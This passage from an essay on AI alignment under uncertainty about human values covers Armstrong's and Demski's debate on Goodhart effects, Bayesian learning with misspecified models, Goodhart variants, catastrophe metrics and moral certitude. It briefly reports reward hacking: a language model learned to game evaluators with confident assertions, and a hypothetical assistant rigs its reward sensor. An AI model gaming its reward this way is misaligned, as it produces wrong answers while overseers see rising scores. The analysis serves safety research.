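or roughly $0.9^{40}$, which is about 1.5%. So he is right that it is almost certain.

But this doesn't by itself explain when the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose there is only one stiff variable. If the agent neglects it, the minimum is 0 with probability 0.1 and just under 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.90. If the agent raises it along with the others, they all reach 0.98. So if a stiff variable needs 40 times as much investment as the others, the agent should protect even one. The gradual change that Armstrong describes occurs if a stiff variable gets one fortieth of the value from the same investment, and so needs 1,600 times as much to catch up. The agent then starts treating all the variables equally when 39 are stiff. The agent's caution therefore depends on how much investment stiff variables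 need, as well as on the prior.

### A prior that its designer made up

Armstrong chose the numbers in his model to show how an agent would behave with them. Nobody drew the 100 important variables from a population, and Armstrong doesn't claim to believe that people care about exactly 100 things out of 1,000. The distribution is an engineered prior, and the agent relies on it entirely because it never observes anything.

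Some of the designer's numbers could be badly wrong without doing any harm. If the objective is the minimum and no variable is stiff, the agent raises all 1,005 variables equally whether people care about one of the unknown variables or all of them. Errors matter more when the objective is the mean. If the designer writes that 10 of the unknown variables matter when 100 do, the agent puts nearly everything into the five known variables, and the average result is 0.80 instead of 1.17.

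The agent treated the stiff variables better because the candidate utility functions changed. Each candidate now takes the lowest value in its set of 100 variables instead of the average, while every set remains equally likely. The designer believed that value is fragile and built that belief into the candidates. If she is wrong, the agent loses value by being cautious. With 40 stiff variables, the agent that protects everything gets a mean of 0.62, when it could have had 1.15.

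Armstrong lists further limits. A designer might not have a list of 1,000 variables to start from. She might also suspect that people care about something without knowing whether they want more of it or less. If she gives the two possibilities even odds and the agent's objective averages over them, they cancel out and the agent ignores the variable, like the robot that was indifferent to lava.

He also considers an agent that aims at coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He has criticisms of that goal but doesn't know how to turn them into a utility function, and he expects people would come up with more if they had time. The designer would need a process that predicts such objections and adds them automatically, and Armstrong isn't sure this would work.

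### A mixture of imperfect functions

Demski starts *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* with what he calls a loose intuition. If it is unsafe to optimise a utility function that is only roughly right, why would it be safe to optimise a weighted average of several such functions, which is also only roughly right? The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

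The objection fails if the weights are correct. The assistant that moved the papers to the garage was maximising an average that matched neither candidate utility function, but no other choice was better given what it knew. The weights in an engineered prior aren't guaranteed to be correct, so the objection has force in that case.

An experiment with language models shows how averaging can fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Its reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to the solution being correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write statements like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

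The researchers then averaged the scores of four different evaluators. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model learned to write in ways that most of the evaluators scored highly. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, so a single evaluator that gave a solution a near-zero probability of being correct could have sharply lowered its reward. Averaging cancels errors that the evaluators don't share, but these evaluators shared a weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already found that combining several reward models reduces this kind of exploitation without eliminating it.

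The experiments averaged flawed judges, and nobody had claimed that one of the judges was right, so the results don't test a well-chosen prior over utility functions. The remedy that worked best was to show a single evaluator the correct answer to some of the problems. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for just 1% of them, accuracy declined only slightly. This remedy has no obvious counterpart for human values.

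In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) says more about when a mixture is safe. He imagines a robot in the middle of a row of three squares. One candidate utility function gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and the other does the same for the right. If the robot gives the left candidate a probability of 50.1%, it goes left and stays there. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted this policy in advance if each candidate was equally likely to end up with the higher probability, because sharing the time between the two sides would waste turns in the middle.

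So Armstrong thinks our fear of such results comes from things we know about our values and haven't told the agent. He concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold. The agent must average over the candidate utility functions instead of following the likeliest one, and the candidates must be on a common scale. They must include the ideal utility function, with no penalty to its probability. If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the designer must include that too.

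He thinks the condition about penalties is the hardest to meet. Human values are probably complicated, so a prior that favours simple functions will tend to rank the ideal one low. The argument that everyone would accept the policy in advance then fails, because the ideal function no longer has an equal chance of being the favourite. That argument works only if the process that produces priors is unbiased, even though nobody drew the utility function at random.

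### How much weight the true function needs

Demski next objects that an agent may completely sacrifice the true utility function even when it is among the candidates. Suppose the true function has weight 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. An option that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others has an expected utility of 0.4. An option that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on both of the others has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent picks it.

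Demski says that the true function needs a weight of more than one half to be sure of any consideration. The proof is short. Scale every candidate so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Let $u^*$ be the true function, $w$ its weight, and $M$ the weighted average of all the candidates. Let $b$ be the option that is best according to $u^*$, and $a$ the one the agent chooses. The other candidates give $a$ at most 1 and give $b$ at least 0, so

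$$w\,u^*(a)+(1-w)\;\ge\;M(a)\;\ge\;M(b)\;\ge\;w,$$

and therefore

$$u^*(a)\;\ge\;2-\frac1w .$$

When the true function has a weight of 0.6, the agent gets at least a third of that function's best possible score, and at 0.9 it gets at least 0.89 of it. At one half or below, there is no guarantee, and the example with 0.4 shows that the agent can score zero on the true function.

Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable causes steep losses, he expects the damage to be limited. To see why, suppose the agent divides one unit of resources between something the true function values and something that both of the others value. With linear utilities, a true function of weight 0.4 gets nothing. If utility is the square root of the share, the agent maximises

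$$0.4\sqrt{x}+0.6\sqrt{1-x},$$

which gives the true function a share of 4/13 and a score of 0.55. The first small amount of resources now makes a large difference to it, so neglecting it completely would be wasteful.

This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers any list of options. Armstrong's reply is about which options will be on the list, and it assumes that the agent can raise the true function's score a little while lowering the other functions' scores only slightly. Even then, a true function with less weight gets less protection, and one with weight 0.01 would score only about 0.01.

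Milder diminishing returns may have very little effect. In Armstrong's version of the three squares, a turn on a square where the robot has already spent $n$ turns is worth $1/(\log n+1)$. He shows that the robot will return to both squares infinitely often, whatever positive probabilities it starts with. But with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should spend about 3,000 turns on the favoured square before it first visits the other, even ignoring the time it takes to cross. With 0.99 and 0.01, it should spend more than $10^{42}$ turns there first.

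Demski wasn't sure he wanted to assume anything about resources. He put more hope in overlap between the candidate utility functions. Each has its weight because it fits the same evidence about people, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. Armstrong's first model shows how much overlap can help. There are about $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 variables from 1,000, so every candidate has a tiny weight. Yet an agent that maximizes the lowest score among the candidates achieves 1.00 on every one, while an agent that knew the right candidate could achieve only 3.09 on it.

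Armstrong's robot can also gain from compromise. Suppose a new square is worth 0.7 per turn to the left candidate and 0.5 to the right. The robot prefers this square to the left one because its average value is 0.60 rather than 0.50. But if another square is worth 1.5 to the left candidate and −0.1 to the right, its average is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though the square has negative value for the right candidate. Armstrong expects results like this when preferences are directly opposed, as when one candidate values creating as many happy lives as possible and another values only preventing suffering.

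Demski expects hard optimisation to make compromise less common. Plans similar to those people have already judged tend to score fairly well under every candidate utility function, because those judgements shaped all the candidates. Scores for unfamiliar plans vary more between candidates, and there are far more unfamiliar plans to search. The plan with the highest average score is therefore likely to score very high under some candidates and very low under others. He mentions that an agent could instead raise each candidate's score to the power of that candidate's weight and multiply the results. The agent would then never reduce one score to zero to increase the others, but it would no longer be maximising expected utility.

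### Learning when no candidate is right

So far, the true utility function has been among the agent's hypotheses. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that an agent usually can't have an exact description of the world among its hypotheses, because it is part of the world and would have to contain a complete model of itself. Demski adds that there may be no true utility function that captures what we want, and that if there is one, the agent may be unable to represent it.

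Armstrong agrees that realizability is needed. He proposes making the set of candidates massive and defining the right utility function as the result of a procedure for constructing it, so that it is in the set by definition. He also says that a designer needn't foresee every future problem, as long as the agent will recognise problems when it meets them.

Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee even if every hypothesis is false. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability it gives to all the evidence so far. The agent's own probability for that evidence is an average over the hypotheses, so it is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Hence

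$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)} .$$

The two logarithms measure how badly the agent and the hypothesis have predicted the evidence. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits, however long the agent keeps predicting.

MIRI lists other things that can go wrong. The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, or be miscalibrated. Its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad, and it may misidentify causes. Hidden quantities matter most here because a person's utility function is a hidden quantity.

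Suppose the owner keeps half of the boxes she sorts, at random. One of the assistant's candidates predicts that she will keep two thirds, and the other predicts one third. Each box she keeps doubles the odds in favour of the first candidate, and each box she throws out halves them. After 10,000 boxes, the numbers kept and thrown out will typically differ by about 100, so the assistant will be almost certain of one candidate, at odds of about $2^{100}$ to one. If she goes on sorting forever, it will switch between the candidates infinitely often. If the candidates call for different actions, it will act confidently on each in turn.

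An error about one thing can also spoil what the agent learns about another. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gives an example in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022). An agent predicts a sequence of bits. One of its hypotheses is right about the even-numbered bits, but none is right about the odd-numbered ones, so the agent may never learn to predict the even-numbered ones either.

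The same could happen with the owner's belongings. Suppose she keeps 80% of her old furniture and treasures her papers. One candidate correctly predicts that she will keep 80% of the furniture but gives the papers no value. The other is right about the papers but predicts that she will keep only 60% of the furniture. After the assistant has watched her sort 100 pieces, the odds are about 9,400 to 1 in favour of the candidate that is wrong about the papers.

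A Bayesian who uses a wrong model tends to settle on whichever version of it fits the data best. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) points out that this happens whatever quantity one wants to estimate. The version that best fits the furniture needn't be the best guide to the papers. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poorly chosen prior. In ordinary models with a limited number of parameters, more data reduces the prior's influence but generally doesn't repair a wrong likelihood.

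Sometimes the agent doesn't settle on the best fit. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives an example where the posterior never converges on the best available hypothesis, even though that hypothesis has substantial prior weight. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), convergence generally needs stronger conditions when the model is wrong.

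Jewson reviews several remedies. A common one is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the assistant that watches the owner sort 10,000 boxes would reach odds of about a thousand to one instead of $2^{100}$. Its opinion would still swing, but more slowly, and someone would have to choose the power.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

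*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. For example, an instrument may understate wind speeds that exceed its design limits. In causal Goodhart, acting on a system breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal, as when someone uses wind measurements to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. The assistant that rigged its reward sensor is another case. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

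Armstrong's model leaves most of this out. Its variables take exactly the values the agent chooses, and the only failure it can show is neglect of something people care about. A commenter objected that it doesn't cover changes in how the known variables behave under heavy optimisation, or actions with perverse effects on them. Armstrong answered that the agent will become more cautious if a designer expects such a change and includes it. Suppose she believes a known variable has an even chance of collapsing to 0 if the agent pushes it above 10. Pushing it to 14.1 is then worth about 7 on average, so the agent stops at 10, but only because she thought of the collapse beforehand. Asked about adversaries, Armstrong said the model doesn't really deal with them.

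Calibrated estimates largely deal with regressional Goodhart but, as Demski warned, not with extremes that the agent has rarely encountered. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the distribution of large discrepancies between the measure and the goal determines whether optimising too hard is merely useless or harmful. A designer who wants her prior to cover such extremes therefore has to know how often very large errors occur.

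Demski suggests that an agent facing adversaries may need to choose partly at random, as players do in many games. A commenter on the essay argued that mixing objectives does help with causal errors. In the commenter's example, an AI that equated human happiness with endorphins might fill the universe with drugged rats. If it gave half the weight to a different measure of life satisfaction, it might prefer something that scored well on both, as real happiness is more likely to do than most alternatives. Demski answered with his example of paperclips and staples, and the commenter conceded that mixing can't rescue a bad enough objective.

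### How broad is broad enough?

In Demski's reconstruction of the case for a broad prior, a prior can be worse than our real uncertainty only if it gives the right candidate too little weight, so a prior that gives every plausible candidate a reasonable amount of weight should be safe.

We can make this precise. Let $P$ be the designer's real uncertainty, and suppose the prior $Q$ gives every candidate at least a fraction $c$ of the weight that $P$ gives it. For predictions this works well, because the agent's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/c)$ bits worse than if it had used $P$. For choices, the proof about one half applies with $P$ in place of the true function. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the chosen option's expected utility under $P$ can fall short of the best by as much as

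$$\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

That is 0.11 when $c$ is 0.9, but when $c$ is one half it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Suppose a designer finds ten candidates equally plausible but, to be safe, spreads the weight evenly over a thousand. Then $c$ is 0.01. She loses at most 7 bits of predictive accuracy, but if the agent acts before it has learned much, the other 990 candidates can outweigh the ten she finds plausible. So spreading the weight widely is sound for an agent that will see decisive evidence before it does anything important.

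For an agent that won't, closeness is a better standard. Suppose that for every option, the weighted average $M$ is within $d$ of the true function. Then

$$u^*(a)\;\ge\;M(a)-d\;\ge\;M(b)-d\;\ge\;u^*(b)-2d .$$

Maximising an average that is never off by more than 0.05 therefore loses at most 0.1, even if the true function isn't among the candidates. This is one way to make Demski's idea of overlap exact. However, the guarantee requires the average to be this accurate for every option. A designer can compare the average with people's judgements on options that people understand, but a powerful optimiser may choose one that they don't.

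A commenter under Demski's essay proposed a weaker requirement. The true preferences needn't be on the list, as long as some candidate on it would veto every plan that they would veto. Demski replied that such candidates can be outvoted. Suppose every candidate scores an ordinary plan at 0.9, while an unusual plan scores 0 with one candidate of weight 0.05 and 1 with all the others. The ordinary plan averages 0.90 and the unusual plan 0.95, so the agent picks the unusual plan despite that candidate's veto. To prevent this, the designer would have to make that candidate's scale more than about twice as large as the others'.

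## A designer uncertain about her own preferences

If Armstrong's agent correctly believes that 100 of the 1,000 unknown variables matter, it expects a mean of 1.17. If its designer mistakenly writes 10 instead of 100, it expects 4.76 but gets 0.80. Anyone who judged each agent by its own prior would therefore think the mistaken one was four times as good.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assess an agent without using its prior. They argue that a prior the designer builds into an agent is part of the algorithm we are judging. The prior they use for the assessment represents the designer's uncertainty, though they say it could represent a third party's beliefs instead.

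### Preferences nobody has written down yet

Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which comes from lacking facts, from specification uncertainty, which comes from not yet having done the work of writing something down. For example, someone who knows the rules of a card game but has never programmed it can't say beforehand which program will implement those rules. Marklund and colleagues treat a designer's uncertainty about her own reward function as entirely specification uncertainty. They assume that she could state her preferences if she had enough time, and that so far she has had almost none.

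Her position is like that of someone who hasn't worked out 347 × 28. That person may assign a probability of 0.6 to the answer being above 9,700, despite already knowing enough to work it out. The usual rules for coherent belief forbid this because they require certainty about every mathematical truth. People do have specification uncertainty, but it doesn't fit easily into the standard account of a subjective prior. It is also unlikely to be precise. A designer without time to state her preferences also lacks time to state a distribution over them, and Demski accepted the argument from subjective uncertainty only for someone whose distribution is precise.

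With the prior on the designer's side, we can assess an agent that has no prior at all. Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over the preferences the designer might turn out to have, the worlds she might be in and the policies she might end up giving the agent. Suppose the attic's owner programs the assistant herself. Before she has thought about it, she gives 0.6 to wanting the space and 0.4 to treasuring the papers. She expects to write down the right utility function with probability 0.9 in either case, and the assistant will simply maximise whatever she writes. Its performance is then

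$$0.6\times0.9\times10+0.4\times0.1\times(-20)=4.6 .$$

The finished assistant will be certain of one utility function. The 4.6 describes her way of designing it, as she sees it beforehand.

### A grid with one good square and one bad one

Marklund and colleagues want to tell a catastrophe from a result that is merely less than ideal, and they illustrate their definition with a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap round. The world is always in one of these squares. The designer wants it to be near a "seek" square $S^+$ and away from an "avoid" square $S^-$. If $d$ counts the steps between two squares, the reward for being in square $s$ is

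$$r^*(s)=e^{-d(S^+,s)^2/50}-e^{-d(S^-,s)^2/50}.$$

Being five steps from the seek square adds 0.61 to the reward, and being ten steps away adds 0.14.

Under the prior, the good square and the bad square are each equally likely to be any of the 2,304 squares, independently of each other. Any given square is as likely to be close to the bad one as to the good one, so its average reward is 0. Any path chosen independently of the designer's preferences therefore also has an average reward of 0. Marklund and colleagues call this average the orthogonal value.

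The prior also assumes that people have been improving the world for some time, so the starting square is probably near the seek square, typically within about ten steps. If the designer deploys no agent, people continue to improve the world, and on each turn it moves one step closer to the seek square with probability 0.8. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn, this gives a baseline value of about 7.8 out of a maximum of 10. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the starting square and 3.7 from future improvements.

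A performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value and $V^{\emptyset}$ the baseline. An agent that brings the result down to 3.9 has undone half the benefit of human activity, so $\eta$ is 0.5. The measure can be harsh. A robot that always chooses to stay in the starting square gets 4.1, which makes $\eta$ about 0.47, though all it has done is stop things from getting better.

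All of this depends on the link between the designer's preferences and the state of the world. If she thought the starting square and people's later moves had nothing to do with what she wanted, the baseline would also be 0, and an agent would have no benefit to undo. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is meaningful only if the baseline is above the orthogonal value. They consider the opposite case contrived, but it would seem plausible to someone who believed that people had, on the whole, made the world worse by her standards.

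They also call their exact distributions "quite arbitrary", and they chose them to make the example concrete. The 7.8 follows from numbers theorists chose, so no actual designer holds this prior, even in this example, where it is supposed to state the designer's uncertainty.

In a richer world the average reward would vary from state to state, so Marklund and colleagues define the orthogonal value by the unrelated path with the shortest computer program. In the block-building game Minecraft, a program of about 12 symbols can describe a random jumble of blocks or a world of empty air, but neither contains the city that a player has spent months building. The shortest program depends on the programming language, as it did for simplicity priors, but Marklund and colleagues expect all the common languages to give similarly bleak worlds.

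### Has the standard moved or become objective?

When the assistant had only one owner, there was no population distribution $P$ to check the agent's $Q$ against. The designer's belief can serve as $P$, and then an agent can't improve its score by being more confident.

But a friend of the owner who assigns probability 0.9 to her wanting the space will calculate that emptying the attic is worth 7, while a designer who assigns 0.6 will calculate −2. Both calculations are correct. The disagreement may not matter for the theorems that Marklund and colleagues hope to prove, because a result of the form "a designer with these beliefs should expect this agent to be catastrophic" can be true whoever turns out to be right about the attic. It matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to switch the agent on, because she needs to know whether the beliefs are any good.

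Specification uncertainty allows one check that a prior over humanity's values doesn't. The designer can write down quick guesses about her own preferences and compare them with her answers after more thought. Suppose she assigned a probability of 0.6 to each of a hundred guesses, such as that she would give up ten units of speed for one of safety. She should still agree with about sixty of them after an afternoon's thought. If she agrees with only thirty, her prior was badly calibrated, and she can tell without relying on anyone else's opinion. The test is easiest to run on small questions, and her calibration may be worse on large ones. It also assumes that thinking reveals her existing preferences rather than changing them.

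### Refining values before acting on them

Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies cases in which thinking does change people's values. In its main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange together. At first, each sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. After more thought, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, to grow more of the trees, and the baker realises that he mainly wants the rind, for his pastries. The option of dividing the orange turns out to include several different acts, and one of them, giving her the seeds and him the rind, suits both better than half each.

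London and Mohseni model this by splitting an act $A$ into two more specific acts, $A\wedge B_1$ and $A\wedge B_2$. Before she reflects, the arborist doesn't know what values $u_1$ and $u_2$ she will give them, or the probability $q$ she will give to the first if she does $A$. She has a distribution $\mu$ over how all three might come out. The **refinement reflection principle** says that her present value for $A$ must equal the value she expects to give it afterwards:

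$$U_0(A)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big].$$

If she expects to value dividing the orange more highly after reflection, she should already value it more highly. The principle still allows reflection to raise or lower her valuation unexpectedly.

Suppose dividing the orange is worth 5 to her and fighting is worth 4. She thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, she will value the seeds and the rind at 5 each. Otherwise, she will value the seeds at 8 and the rind at 2. If $q$ is one half, the average is 5 in both cases, as the principle requires. But after reflecting she can choose the better division, which has an even chance of being worth 8 or 5. She therefore expects 6.5, so reflection is worth 1.5 to her.

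The general theorem says that such a gain is always positive, and the proof takes one line. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and it is strictly above it if the numbers differ and both weights are positive, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(u_1,u_2)\big]>\mathbb E\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big]=U_0(A).$$

This requires the reflection principle, some chance that the two acts will differ in value, a positive probability for each act, and reflection that does not itself lower her utility. She must also currently rank the act she refines at least as high as any other. If each round of reflection lowers her utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should continue while the next round's expected gain is at least that amount. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and a loss of 0.5 per round, she should reflect twice, for a net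 expected gain of 1.1.

Good's theorem about free information is similar, but there the agent learns about the world while her options stay the same. Here the designer finds acts she hadn't distinguished before and gains by choosing among them.

Finer distinctions can also remove the need for a common scale. Suppose someone values both honesty and compassion but can't say how much honesty is worth how much compassion. Telling a friend the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, and staying silent scores 4 and 6. She notices that she could tell him in private, which scores 8 and 7. This is at least as good as either alternative on both values, so she no longer needs weights. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability under mild assumptions, though some dilemmas will remain after any amount of reflection.

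They conclude from results like these that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". An agent that starts maximising with a designer's first rough list of utility functions skips the stage in which she would refine her preferences.

### What is the distribution over?

Suppose the arborist is in a strange mood when she reflects. Each of the two divisions of the orange is worth 5 to her, but her mood raises her rating of one to 8 and lowers her rating of the other to 2. She picks the first and gets 5. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the reflection principle doesn't rule it out, because that principle constrains only the weighted average of the two ratings. To be sure of a real gain, she needs each rating to be right on average for the act it describes.

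London and Mohseni's model doesn't include this kind of error, because it takes the refined utilities to be what the acts are worth to her. That is reasonable if reflection determines what she values. But if she uses reflection to discover something that was already true of her, as Marklund and colleagues assume, the theorem needs the further assumption about each rating.

London and Mohseni say that each possibility $\mu$ covers is one way the designer's beliefs and utilities might settle after careful consideration. So $\mu$ is a forecast of where that consideration will lead her, and she can find out whether it was accurate by going through it. They contrast this with earlier work by the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which a person has a fixed but unknown value and learns about it by Bayes' rule.

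Their paper leaves some room for both readings. It treats the real agent's view as a coarse part of the view of an ideal agent who has already drawn every possible distinction, which suggests that there is something to discover. But it also says that inquiry "can alter values themselves". Suppose the arborist would come to prefer the seeds after talking to the baker, and the rind after reading a cookbook. Then a probability of 0.6 that she will prefer the seeds is not well defined until we say whether she will talk or read. The designer with enough time to state her preferences has the same problem, since her answer could depend on how she spends the time. Her prior over $r^*$ is well defined only if she says how she will reflect, or if every reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to the same answer.

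### Values as the output of a procedure

Armstrong embraces this dependence, since he defines the right utility function as whatever a construction process produces. Normative assumptions determine how each observation of a person should change the result.

This makes clear what the agent's probabilities are about. Suppose the process gives the owner's letters whatever value she states after a week of calm thought. The agent may be 60% sure that she will say she treasures them, and a week later everyone can check whether she does. The agent's uncertainty is partly about facts and partly, like specification uncertainty, about the result of a calculation nobody has finished.

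However, another designer could define her utility by what she does with the letters every spring. If she says she treasures them but always throws some away, the first process might assign a utility of −20 to throwing them out, and the second might assign 10. Each designer's agent could predict the output of its own process perfectly, and the two agents would still do opposite things. Making realizability true by definition guarantees that the agent's list includes the target, but it doesn't show that the designer chose a good target.

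A designer who is unsure which process to use could put probabilities on both. But then she is again assuming realizability, in this case that one of the two processes is right, and she has to explain what would make it right. Demski leans towards methods that work when no hypothesis is true, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. He added that he might not yet have fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

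### When the designer has no preference to find

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic", which gives further reason to doubt that a person already has a utility function to write down. On their account, people start from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, and work out a preference when they have to choose. They propose modelling this in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can in that context, and then decides.

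The second step can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for moving would be enough to make her prefer it, but it may well not be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences of this kind.

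No single utility function can represent such a person, since it would rank one option above the other or make them equal. A set of utility functions can, if she counts as preferring one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function in the set assigns 10 to staying and 4 to moving, and another assigns 3 to staying and 8 to moving. An agent that treats these as candidates for her true utility function, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, calculates an expected utility of 7.2 for staying and 5.6 for moving, so it acts as if she preferred to stay. It also calculates that learning the true function would raise its expected utility to 9.2, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to ask her which function is true, even though she has no answer.

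If more thought would lead the designer to rank the options, she has specification uncertainty and the probabilities make sense. If it wouldn't, the probabilities misrepresent a gap in her preferences as ignorance. An agent that can't tell which case applies will probably assume the first, because its model can't represent the second.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learned reward functions can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and the owner's garage and attic may well be such a case. They would have broader systems follow norms for their roles, agreed on by the people affected, instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. A designer who took this advice would still have to decide what to do when she was unsure what the norms required.

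### Credence in a moral claim

A designer may want her agent to do what is right as well as what she wants, and she may be unsure what is right. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, so for them this uncertainty is like any other. She can be 70% sure that animals' suffering matters as much as people's, just as she can be 70% sure that it will rain. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes. On a simple version of this view, there is no moral fact for her to be 70% sure of.

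The philosopher Michael Smith turned this into a precise challenge in 2002. *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge, 2003) sets out his argument. Smith distinguishes three features of a person's moral judgement: certitude, how certain they are of it; importance, how important they take its subject to be; and robustness, how stable it is when they learn or reflect. A desire has a strength, which can be more or less stable over time. Stability can account for robustness, but that leaves only strength to account for both certitude and importance.

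A single number can't represent both how confident someone is that a thing has value and how much value she thinks it has. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, describe someone who is fairly unsure that autonomy has great value and very sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. If she gives probability 0.2 to autonomy being worth 10 and 0.8 to pleasure being worth 2.5, both products are 2, and two desires of equal strength can't capture the difference between her judgments. Fallenstein and Stiennon's loudness has the same limitation, since it multiplies a candidate's probability by its scale. If Smith is right, a non-cognitivist may have only loudnesses, without separate probabilities and scales. She could still use them to choose an act, but she would have trouble saying what counts as evidence, because a likelihood is the probability of an observation given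 that some claim is true, and on her view there are no moral truths to condition on.

MacAskill and colleagues consider and reject using stability to represent certitude, because the two can differ. Someone can hold strong moral opinions that change with every newspaper she reads. Someone else may start with a low credence that insects have rights, learn a great deal about insects, and end up with the same low credence, which is now much more stable.

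Ridge replies to Smith by making belief part of moral judgement again. A person who judges that she ought to keep the letters expresses approval of whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend, together with a belief that this adviser would recommend keeping them. Her certitude is the strength of the belief, and importance is how strongly she thinks the adviser would approve. James Lenman independently gave a similar answer, in which the adviser is an improved version of the person herself. The view remains non-cognitivist because people can approve of different advisers, and the belief doesn't determine whether the moral judgement is true.

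This answer helps a designer because it turns a prior over utility functions into a prior over what some adviser would say, which is an ordinary factual question. But it doesn't cover doubts about the adviser. She may be certain that a fully informed version of herself would recommend something and still wonder whether that makes it right. Ridge replied that this leaves a very narrow range of cases, and that it isn't clear whether ordinary people have degrees of confidence in their whole conception of the good. Bykvist and Olson (2009) examined both answers in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* and found them inadequate. MacAskill and colleagues object that Lenman's version captures only uncertainty about facts and omits the fundamental moral uncertainty that needed explaining. The cases may be few, but a designer choosing between moral theories could easily be in one of them.

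Ridge later made certitude also depend on how strongly the person approves of the adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone who falls in love would then become less sure of her moral views, because her other desires have grown. If absolute strength counted instead, depression would make her less sure of her moral views.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that a desire-like state can have enough structure to capture both how certain someone is that an act is wrong and how wrong she thinks it is. He uses the philosopher Mark Schroeder's attitude of "being for" something. Someone who is certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it weakly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming it strongly. The two degrees can therefore vary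 separately, as Smith's challenge requires. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone can be for blaming an act without thinking it wrong, for example because a demon will torture her family otherwise.

They also doubt that one can compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a belief, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that maximises expected utility has to go further and multiply the two. If a medicine has a 0.9 chance of prolonging a patient's life, and the agent's designer assigns 0.5 to the claim that prolonging it would be good, the agent has to multiply 0.9 by 0.5. This makes sense only if both numbers are degrees of the same kind of thing.

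In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2017) rejected two further proposals by John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder. Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2020) discussed a newer proposal of Ridge's in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that non-cognitivists still struggle to explain moral certitude, though they allow that an explanation may be possible. They find it not credible to deny that people are sometimes morally uncertain, and the leading non-cognitivists agree that a good theory has to explain such uncertainty.

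A designer who accepts Ridge's original account can keep her prior and update it as she learns more about what her adviser would say. The prior does not cover her choice of adviser, just as Armstrong's did not cover the choice of construction process. If she comes to admire a different adviser, her probabilities will change, but not through Bayesian updating.

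## Averaging, worst-case choice and quantilizing under the same prior

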